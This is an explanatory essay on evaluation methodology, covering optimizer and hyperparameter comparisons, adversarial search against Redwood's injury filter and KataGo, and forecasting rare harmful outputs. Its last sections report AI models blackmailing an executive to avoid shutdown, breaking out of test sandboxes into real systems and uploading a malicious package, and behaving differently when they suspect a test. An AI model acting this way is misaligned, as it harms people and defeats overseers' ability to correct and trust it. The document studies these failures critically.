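Cooper and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ashia Wilson and others that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The original search tried a grid of learning rates for each optimiser but left Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default of $10^{-8}$. SGD and Heavy Ball classified more test images correctly than Adam, which supports the conclusion that non-adaptive optimisers outperform adaptive ones. Cooper and colleagues then ran a second search that also varied $\epsilon$, up to very large values. Adam now did about as well as the other two, which supports the opposite conclusion. Each setting had five runs, and the error bars were small enough to make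 either result look secure.

The formula explains the reversal. Suppose one parameter has slopes of about 1 and another about 0.001. At $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam divides each slope by roughly its own size, so both parameters move by about the learning rate $\alpha$. At $\epsilon = 10^{10}$, $\sqrt{v}$ hardly matters, and the update is almost exactly $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$. With $\alpha = 6 \times 10^{9}$, this equals $0.6\,m$, which is a Heavy Ball update.

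An obvious objection is that a huge $\epsilon$ switches off Adam's adaptation, so the second search did not vindicate adaptive optimisers. Cooper and colleagues knew this before they ran the experiment, and they accept that a narrower claim about small values of $\epsilon$ might have survived. The second search refutes the broad claim that Adam is worse on this task, but leaves open whether adaptation itself reduces accuracy.

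Their other example does not have this problem. They trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov momentum, a close relative. Nesterov did better when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Leaving five values out of the first grid was enough to reverse the result.

### The evil demon

To find out when such reversals are possible, Cooper and colleagues borrow Descartes's evil demon, which puts all its effort into deceiving people. Their demon can run any permitted search with any grid or distribution, and can delete logs it dislikes. It cannot control the random numbers, but it can repeat a search until it gets the results it wants. An honest reader then applies the conclusion function to the remaining logs. The demon represents the worst case, but an ordinary researcher who picks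 a grid out of habit could produce the same logs by accident.

The demon has a limited amount of computing time, $t$. Write $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring this about, in an expected time of at most $t$", and $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the reader concludes $p$". A way of drawing conclusions resists deception if

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right)$$

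The demon must not be able to make the reader conclude $p$ from some logs and the opposite from others. The experiment on Adam fails this test because one search supports $p$ and another supports the opposite.

The general defence is to be more sceptical. Let $\mathcal{B}_n$ be the conclusions of a naive reader who trusts the logs. A sceptical reader accepts $p$ only if the naive reader would, and if the demon could not have led the naive reader to $\neg p$:

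$$\mathcal{B}_* p \equiv \mathcal{B}_n p \wedge \neg \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n \neg p$$

Suppose the demon could get the sceptical reader to accept either $p$ or $\neg p$. The sceptical reader accepts $p$ only if the demon cannot lead the naive reader to $\neg p$, and accepts $\neg p$ only if the demon can lead the naive reader to $\neg p$. These conditions contradict each other, so the defence works, but using it requires knowing everything the demon could do.

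Cooper and colleagues therefore give a version for random search that people can carry out. The researcher runs $K \times R$ random settings, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, and draws a conclusion from each group separately. The sceptical reader accepts a conclusion only if all $R$ groups agree. This resists any demon with time $t$, measured in training runs, if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

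The number $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted random distributions can differ. None may make any set of values more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely as another does. With groups of 10 runs and $\gamma = 0.1$, a defence against a demon with a million runs needs 522 groups, or 5,220 runs. If the demon has four times as many runs, the defence needs only twice as many groups. But at $\gamma = 1$, defending against a million runs takes about 469,000 runs.

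The theorem guarantees consistency, but not that the conclusion is true. It also assumes away the most common mistake, which is for one search to leave out values that another can reach. No finite $\gamma$ covers both searches in that case, so people must agree on a range before the guarantee means anything. Requiring unanimity is also harsh, because even if a better method won in 99 per cent of groups, all 522 would agree only about once in 200 attempts.

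In practice, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They first shifted the range for $\epsilon$ until Adam's performance started to get worse, then trained each optimiser 200 times with random settings. Next, they sampled 11 logs and took the majority conclusion, repeating this 10,000 times. "SGD does not beat Adam" was the majority conclusion about 79 per cent of the time, and "Heavy Ball does not beat Adam" about 83 per cent. A reader who requires 75 per cent agreement would accept both conclusions, but at 80 per cent would accept only the one about Heavy Ball, and at 90 per cent neither.

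### Untuned baselines in language-model training

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Since 2023, many researchers have proposed replacements that they say reach the same loss with half as much training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), traced much of this claimed advantage to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several of the comparisons used AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the entire speedup claimed for the replacements. Wen and colleagues used a rate of 0.008 for their own smallest model, about 13 times higher.

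One study tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any value that clearly helped, and repeating until no change did. None of the others was more than 1.4 times as fast as this better-tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have been fair either. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimiser, Lion. In another test, doubling the best learning rate for the optimiser Soap eliminated its lead over a competitor, Mars. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the experiment is unusual. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate much lower than usual.

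*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports one of the twofold gains, from giving different parts of the network different learning rates. Wen and colleagues list it among the works that used the weak recipe, but they did not include its method among the ten rivals they tested. Their finding weakens the evidence for that gain but does not show that the method fails.

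Carefully tuned studies can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimisers extensively, but found that Mars beat an optimiser called Muon, the opposite of Wen's result. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments processed much less text per update.

The shrinking advantage of the new optimisers may be partly due to poor tuning. Tuning large models directly takes too much compute, so researchers predict their settings from smaller ones, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. If a layer grows from 512 inputs and outputs to 2,048, Adam's learning rate should fall to a quarter, but Muon's should stay the same. Some large studies had applied Adam's rule to Muon.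 When each optimiser had a suitable rule, Muon, Soap and a third rival stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared with unsuitable rules.

Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with computing power. If loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, then lowering it by 2 per cent takes

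$$0.98^{-1/0.05} = 0.98^{-20} \approx 1.5$$

times as much computation. A setting that raises a rival's loss by 2 per cent could therefore hide an advantage of 1.4 times.

Wen and colleagues also predicted their settings for the largest models from those of smaller models, using a separate formula for each optimiser. They checked the AdamW prediction at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search and found that it was close to the best setting. If the prediction for Muon was less accurate, Muon would look slower than it is. The two studies also used different data and amounts of training, so they do not show whether the advantage really shrinks.

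*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and recommends a comparable tuning budget for every competing optimiser.

### Sensitivity as a property of the method

A failure can count against a method even when better settings exist. If the method works only within a narrow range of values, many users will choose values outside that range, and it will fail for them. Any fair description of the method should include this sensitivity.

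Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, measured this by simulating a user who can train only a few models. They compared ways of restraining the discriminator, using larger networks than in the study of seven GANs. With a gradient penalty, the user had to try at least six settings to reach an FID below 100. With spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer to limit how strongly it can amplify its input, two settings were enough for a better score. A gradient penalty also has a strength to tune, which takes up some of the user's few training runs.

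That comparison also depends on how long the models are trained. Kurach and colleagues stopped every model after a fixed number of discriminator updates, and found that models with a gradient penalty would probably have improved with another 100,000 updates. They recommended spectral normalisation for users with little computing power, and adding the gradient penalty for users with more.

Anyone who has kept a full log can calculate this kind of curve. Sort the scores of $n$ random settings from best to worst, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, with lower scores better. The expected best score after $k$ random tries is

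$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \left[\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^{k} - \left(\frac{n-i}{n}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that $s_i$ is the best score among the $k$ tries. For example, suppose that method A has an FID of 40 at half of all settings and 100 at the rest, while method B has an FID of 30 at 5 per cent of settings and 100 at the rest:

| Settings tried | Expected best FID, method A | Expected best FID, method B |
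|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 41.9 | 84.2 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 55.1 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 35.4 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

Method B overtakes method A once each has been tried with 38 hyperparameter settings. A laboratory that tries 100 settings will correctly report that B is better, but a student who tries five will usually find that B hardly works. Reporting only the best score would hide how much the result depends on the number of settings tried, so Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of best scores at a fixed budget.

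The share of settings that fail is a useful second figure (50 per cent for A and 95 per cent for B), but it depends on the range searched. Suppose a method works at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 and fails at all others. If a search draws rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.01, as Lucic's did, two-thirds of them will fail. If the range covers ten factors of ten instead of three, nine-tenths will fail for the same method.

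Cooper's logs show how this can distort a comparison, in this case by making Heavy Ball look far more fragile than Adam. The researchers varied Heavy Ball's learning rate from almost 0 to almost 1 and its momentum from about 0.5 to 0.99. For Adam, they kept the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$, which acts as its learning rate at these settings, between 0.5 and 0.7. About 60 of the 200 Heavy Ball runs ended at 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, and these failures were concentrated where learning rate and momentum were both high. All 200 Adam runs scored between 91 and 92.2 per cent.

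A report on sensitivity should therefore give the range, the reason for choosing it, and the score that counts as failure. Cooper and colleagues suggest making the range wide enough to include values at which performance starts to decline. Sweeps of this kind support a dependence claim, as the sweep of the KL penalty did for training on human feedback. They support a rate claim only if the experimenter also knows which settings people use. Users rarely pick settings at random from a wide range, and many start from a published default, so how often a method fails in practice may depend more on whether its default works than on how many of the settings in the range do.

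## Searching for inputs and scenarios on which a model fails

Bad hyperparameters harm a system during training. Researchers can also leave a trained system unchanged and look for inputs that make it fail, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their false digits. For a language model, the input may be one sentence or an invented situation with a company, colleagues and emails. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, measured how easily people could find inputs that made a system fail and how often the same system failed on ordinary inputs.

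### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a language model that takes three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. They wanted the fourth sentence never to introduce an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. They trained a smaller network, the classifier, to estimate the chance that a new sentence introduced an injury. The complete system drew sentences from the story-writing model until the classifier accepted one.

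The classifier accepted a sentence only if it put the chance of injury below about 0.2 per cent. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the story-writing model could generate another sentence when that happened. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the filtered sentences 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality.

The filter reduced the share of sentences that introduced an injury from about 2.4 per cent to an estimated 0.003 per cent, or one in 33,000. At that rate, someone reading the system's ordinary output at five seconds a sentence would take about 46 hours on average to find a failure. Contractors who tried to write an injury that the filter would accept needed only 20 minutes on average, or 13 minutes with software that helped them edit. The comparison is loose because the contractors could write sentences that the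 story-writing model would almost never produce.

The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means adding the failures that people have found to the training data, with the right labels, and training again. They replaced 18,910 of the 166,210 training examples with ones from three rounds of attacks, so the training set stayed the same size. Ziegler and colleagues report these results:

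| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failure rate of the filtered system | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Average time to find a failure without tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took twice as long after adversarial training, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. The 95 per cent interval for that rate was zero to 0.007 per cent before the training and zero to 0.0056 per cent after it, and Ziegler and colleagues thought these intervals were probably too narrow. They would have needed about 1.6 million labelled outputs from each version of the system to reliably detect a halving of the rate, and their test set had about 100,000.

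The two measures can also move separately because one common fault can cause most failures in ordinary use, while most of the faults an attacker could find are rare. Suppose ordinary stories trigger one fault in a filter once in 50,000 outputs, and each of 1,000 other faults once in a billion. The total failure rate is 21 in a million. Repairing the common fault cuts that rate by 95 per cent but leaves 1,000 faults for an attacker to find. Repairing 500 of the rare faults instead cuts the rate by only about 2 per cent, but roughly doubles the attacker's work if all the faults are equally easy to find.

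Redwood's results look like those of the second kind of repair. The contractors' examples were quite unlike ordinary stories, so training on these examples had little effect on how the classifier handled ordinary ones. The earlier classifiers failed nearly as often on examples that fooled the final one, which suggests most of the remaining faults had been there from the start.

The 26-minute search time also depends on who is searching. Many of the contractors' later examples were borderline, such as a character who meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died. Members of the research team used other strategies and found more blatant injuries. A longer search time is therefore evidence of robustness to the people and tools used in the search, and a better attacker could find failures much sooner.

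In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He wanted both measures because he worried about a future model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Such a model might wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, and a search over unusual inputs might reveal what it would do then. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that the failure would probably never appear in training but would eventually appear in use. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would protect against that.

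### KataGo and the crippled victim

A sceptic can accept that a search found a failure and still object that the searchers had weakened the system first. A dispute over the board game Go tested this "crippled victim" objection.

Go players take turns placing stones and try to control more of the board than their opponent. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for the game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Users choose how much it searches, measured in visits to possible positions per move.

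In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Freezing did not put KataGo at a disadvantage, because the copy that people download does not learn from its games either. The attacking program won 999 of 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It was trained for 0.3 per cent as many steps as KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs.

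KataGo lost these games by passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree on which stones could not have survived and remove them, and KataGo would have won under that scoring. The researchers instead used Tromp–Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive, so a computer can apply them automatically.

In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, several Go players dismissed the attack as a win on a technicality. One of the researchers replied that the attack used the rules KataGo had trained under, and that with more search KataGo could detect that passing would lose. One critic then withdrew the claim that the programs were playing by different rules. Another accepted that the attack had exposed a gap in the network's intuition but did not think the gap mattered, and compared KataGo to a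 tired driver on a road where a few real children stand among many lifelike models. The commenter argued that an alert driver would check, and that nobody redesigns driving lessons for such a road. The commenter added that people seldom ran KataGo with so little search.

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule that stopped it from passing too early, and the original attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker won by capturing large, ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo had evaluated as safe, so the result no longer depended on a scoring rule. The table gives the best win rates they reported for each attack.

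| KataGo's visits per move | First attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| No search | over 99% | 100% |
| 32 | over 99% | not reported |
| 64 | 54% | not reported |
| 128 | below 10% | not reported |
| 4,096 | not reported | 97% |
| 1 million | not reported | 82% |
| 10 million | not reported | 72% |

The sweep supports the sceptics about the first attack, which had almost stopped working at 128 visits, but refutes them about the later one. More search made KataGo harder to beat with the later attack but did not make it safe. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, and the developers of another program, ELF OpenGo, used about a hundredth as many in games against professionals. The sweep's last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by about 12 percentage points, but even the low end is far above what we would expect from a program that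 loses to amateurs.

Neither attack measures how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. That history stopped being a useful guide to ordinary games once the later attack was public. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used it to beat several more programs.

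### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, to start from positions like those in the attack. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and the attacker lost all 50 games against one later version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

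Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough fixes would withstand new attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. By May 2024, KataGo had received more than twice as much adversarial training as before, but a new attacker still beat it in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

They also ran nine rounds in which they alternately improved the attacker and KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against attackers from earlier rounds, but the newest attacker won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defence. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so a researcher who tested only that attacker at high search could have concluded that the problem was solved.

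All the Go programs known to have this weakness probably used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks fail to follow a ring all the way round. To test whether the weakness depends on this design, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness does not depend on convolutional networks, although a much larger transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

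Redwood's filter and KataGo both learned to resist known failures more easily than they learned the general rule. A human beginner who hears the rule about rings can apply it to rings of any shape, but KataGo needed separate training for different versions of the attack, and new versions kept appearing.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A test of a thousand questions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million questions. Searching for bad inputs would find some failures but would not show how soon users would encounter one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict that time from the riskiest questions in a small test.

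Because a language model draws its words at random, a question that gets a safe answer today could get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, $p$. A test that records one answer per question shows only whether that answer was safe, but a developer can estimate $p$ by drawing many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly. Questions with a $p$ of one in 10,000 and one in a billion both look safe after a single answer, but the first is a much stronger warning.

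To make the pattern among the riskiest questions easier to extend, they convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a riskier question. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of questions that score above $\psi$. For many kinds of distribution, the theory of extreme values predicts that, far enough into the tail,

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. The constants come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with $n$ questions, the riskiest should lie roughly where the share above it is $1/n$. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives a forecast of its score and then of its probability:

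$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The result is a power law: each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest of 100 questions at one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 at one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, $-\log p$ has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds, and the forecasts continue like this:

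| Number of questions | Forecast chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

A deployment can also fail without any especially risky question. If $n$ questions each get one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With 100,000 questions that each have a one in 100,000 chance, that comes to 63 per cent.

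Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions that another model had written to extract dangerous chemical or biological information. They used up to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent with 900 questions and a deployment of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were very inaccurate. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

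The method assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones. If users change what they ask, or an attacker adapts to the model's refusals, the forecast no longer applies. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line, and one score that is high or low by chance can tilt that line. The researchers checked deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand questions to a billion would extend the line a thousand times beyond what they checked, and as with the engineers' acceleration factors, the effect of a small error in the slope would grow with the distance.

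Within those limits, the forecast supports something close to a claim about how often the model fails, unlike the searches in Go and Redwood's attacks. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can produce failures too rare ever to matter in use, and can also miss kinds of failure it was not designed to find. Their method relies on a sample of queries instead, so its accuracy depends on how well the developer guesses what people will ask.

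They also used it on multiple-choice questions about whether an AI assistant would seek power or avoid being switched off, varying the instructions that gave the assistant its job. The forecasts of the riskiest instruction's probability were off by about 0.05 on average. But a model may behave differently when it has a job to do and can choose its own actions than when it picks an answer from a list. Other researchers have tried to test that by building whole scenarios.

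### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known of these tests in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

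The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options. They acknowledged that putting the threat and the secret so close together might have prompted the model to connect them, and said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The 96 per cent is therefore the failure rate under one rare condition, not in normal use.

In a control where the company neither threatened to replace the model nor gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's own, none of the models resorted to blackmail. This is fair evidence for a dependence claim, because it shows that the secret alone was not enough to produce blackmail.

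A model might also blackmail a fictional executive because it recognises a story and plays its part. To examine this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted, and then sorted the runs by its answer:

| What the model said about the situation | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| It was real | 55.1% |
| It was a test | 6.5% |

The model blackmailed much less often in the runs where it called the situation a test than in those where it called it real. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the role-playing objection, since a model playing along with an obvious fiction should blackmail more often when it calls the situation a test. It is weaker evidence that believing a situation is real causes blackmail, because the researchers did not choose at random which runs the model would call real. Something else about a run,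 such as how closely the model had followed the details of the emails, could have affected both its answer and its action. The model may also have called the situation real as part of the role.

The overall rate can also depend heavily on the mix of runs. If the model classified half of the situations as real, the rate would be about 31 per cent. If it classified nine in ten as tests, the rate would be about 11 per cent, even with no change in its behaviour within each group.

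### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers had reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into meaningful phrases. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs repeated what the trainers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, described models in terms of human desires and beliefs, and lacked a clear theory that specified which results would count against it.

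The blackmail study addresses part of this criticism by reporting repeated runs on many models and including a control condition. It is more open to the complaint about theory. A model could write the same email because it is copying the plot of a thriller or because it is acting to preserve itself. Blackmail should fade as the scenario becomes less like fiction if the model is copying a plot, but persist wherever something threatens the model if it is acting to preserve itself. Testing scenarios that range from dramatic to dull would help distinguish these explanations.

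Defenders of staged tests reply that the tests are meant only to show that a behaviour can occur. If someone claims that safety training rules out blackmail, one reproducible scenario disproves the claim, however contrived it is. The explanation also matters little to the person who receives the email, since a threat copied from a thriller does the same harm. This defence holds when the question is whether a model can do such a thing. It doesn't justify quoting the 96 per cent figure as if it described office assistants in general, and critics are right to object when a dramatic example encourages that reading.

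### Tests that reached real systems

In the blackmail study, some of the models said that an invented situation looked real to them. The opposite happened in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

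Anthropic treated this as partly its own mistake, but it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

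These failures happened in the real world, so there is no question of whether they would carry over to it. They show that models can do real damage while wrongly treating a situation as one where nothing is at stake. We can't estimate a failure rate from a handful of disclosed cases without knowing how many tests could have gone wrong in the same way. Most users also never ask a model to attack anything.

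In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said that it was in a test. In the cybersecurity tests, however, telling the models that everything was simulated gave them a reason to go further than they should have. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore make its behaviour better or worse, depending on what the test seems to permit, so developers cannot correct for that belief by assuming that real behaviour will always be worse.

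### Models that suspect a test

This problem arises more often with newer models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

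The rate could have fallen from 39 to 3.1 per cent because the model had become more careful, better at recognising tests, or both. Another model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3 per cent while voicing suspicion less often, which is some evidence that a low rate does not require so much suspicion. However, Opus 5.5 is a different model and may have been careful for other reasons.

When a model often suspects that it is being tested, its overall rate of misbehaviour may reveal little about how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 3 per cent of all runs. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining 4 per cent could be anywhere from zero, if it misbehaved only when suspicious, to 75 per cent, if it misbehaved only when unsuspecting.

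Researchers can narrow this range by separately reporting the runs in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test, as Anthropic did for blackmail, but they would need 2,500 runs to collect 100 of these. Even then, the model may suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that don't arouse suspicion may differ from the others in ways that also affect its behavior.
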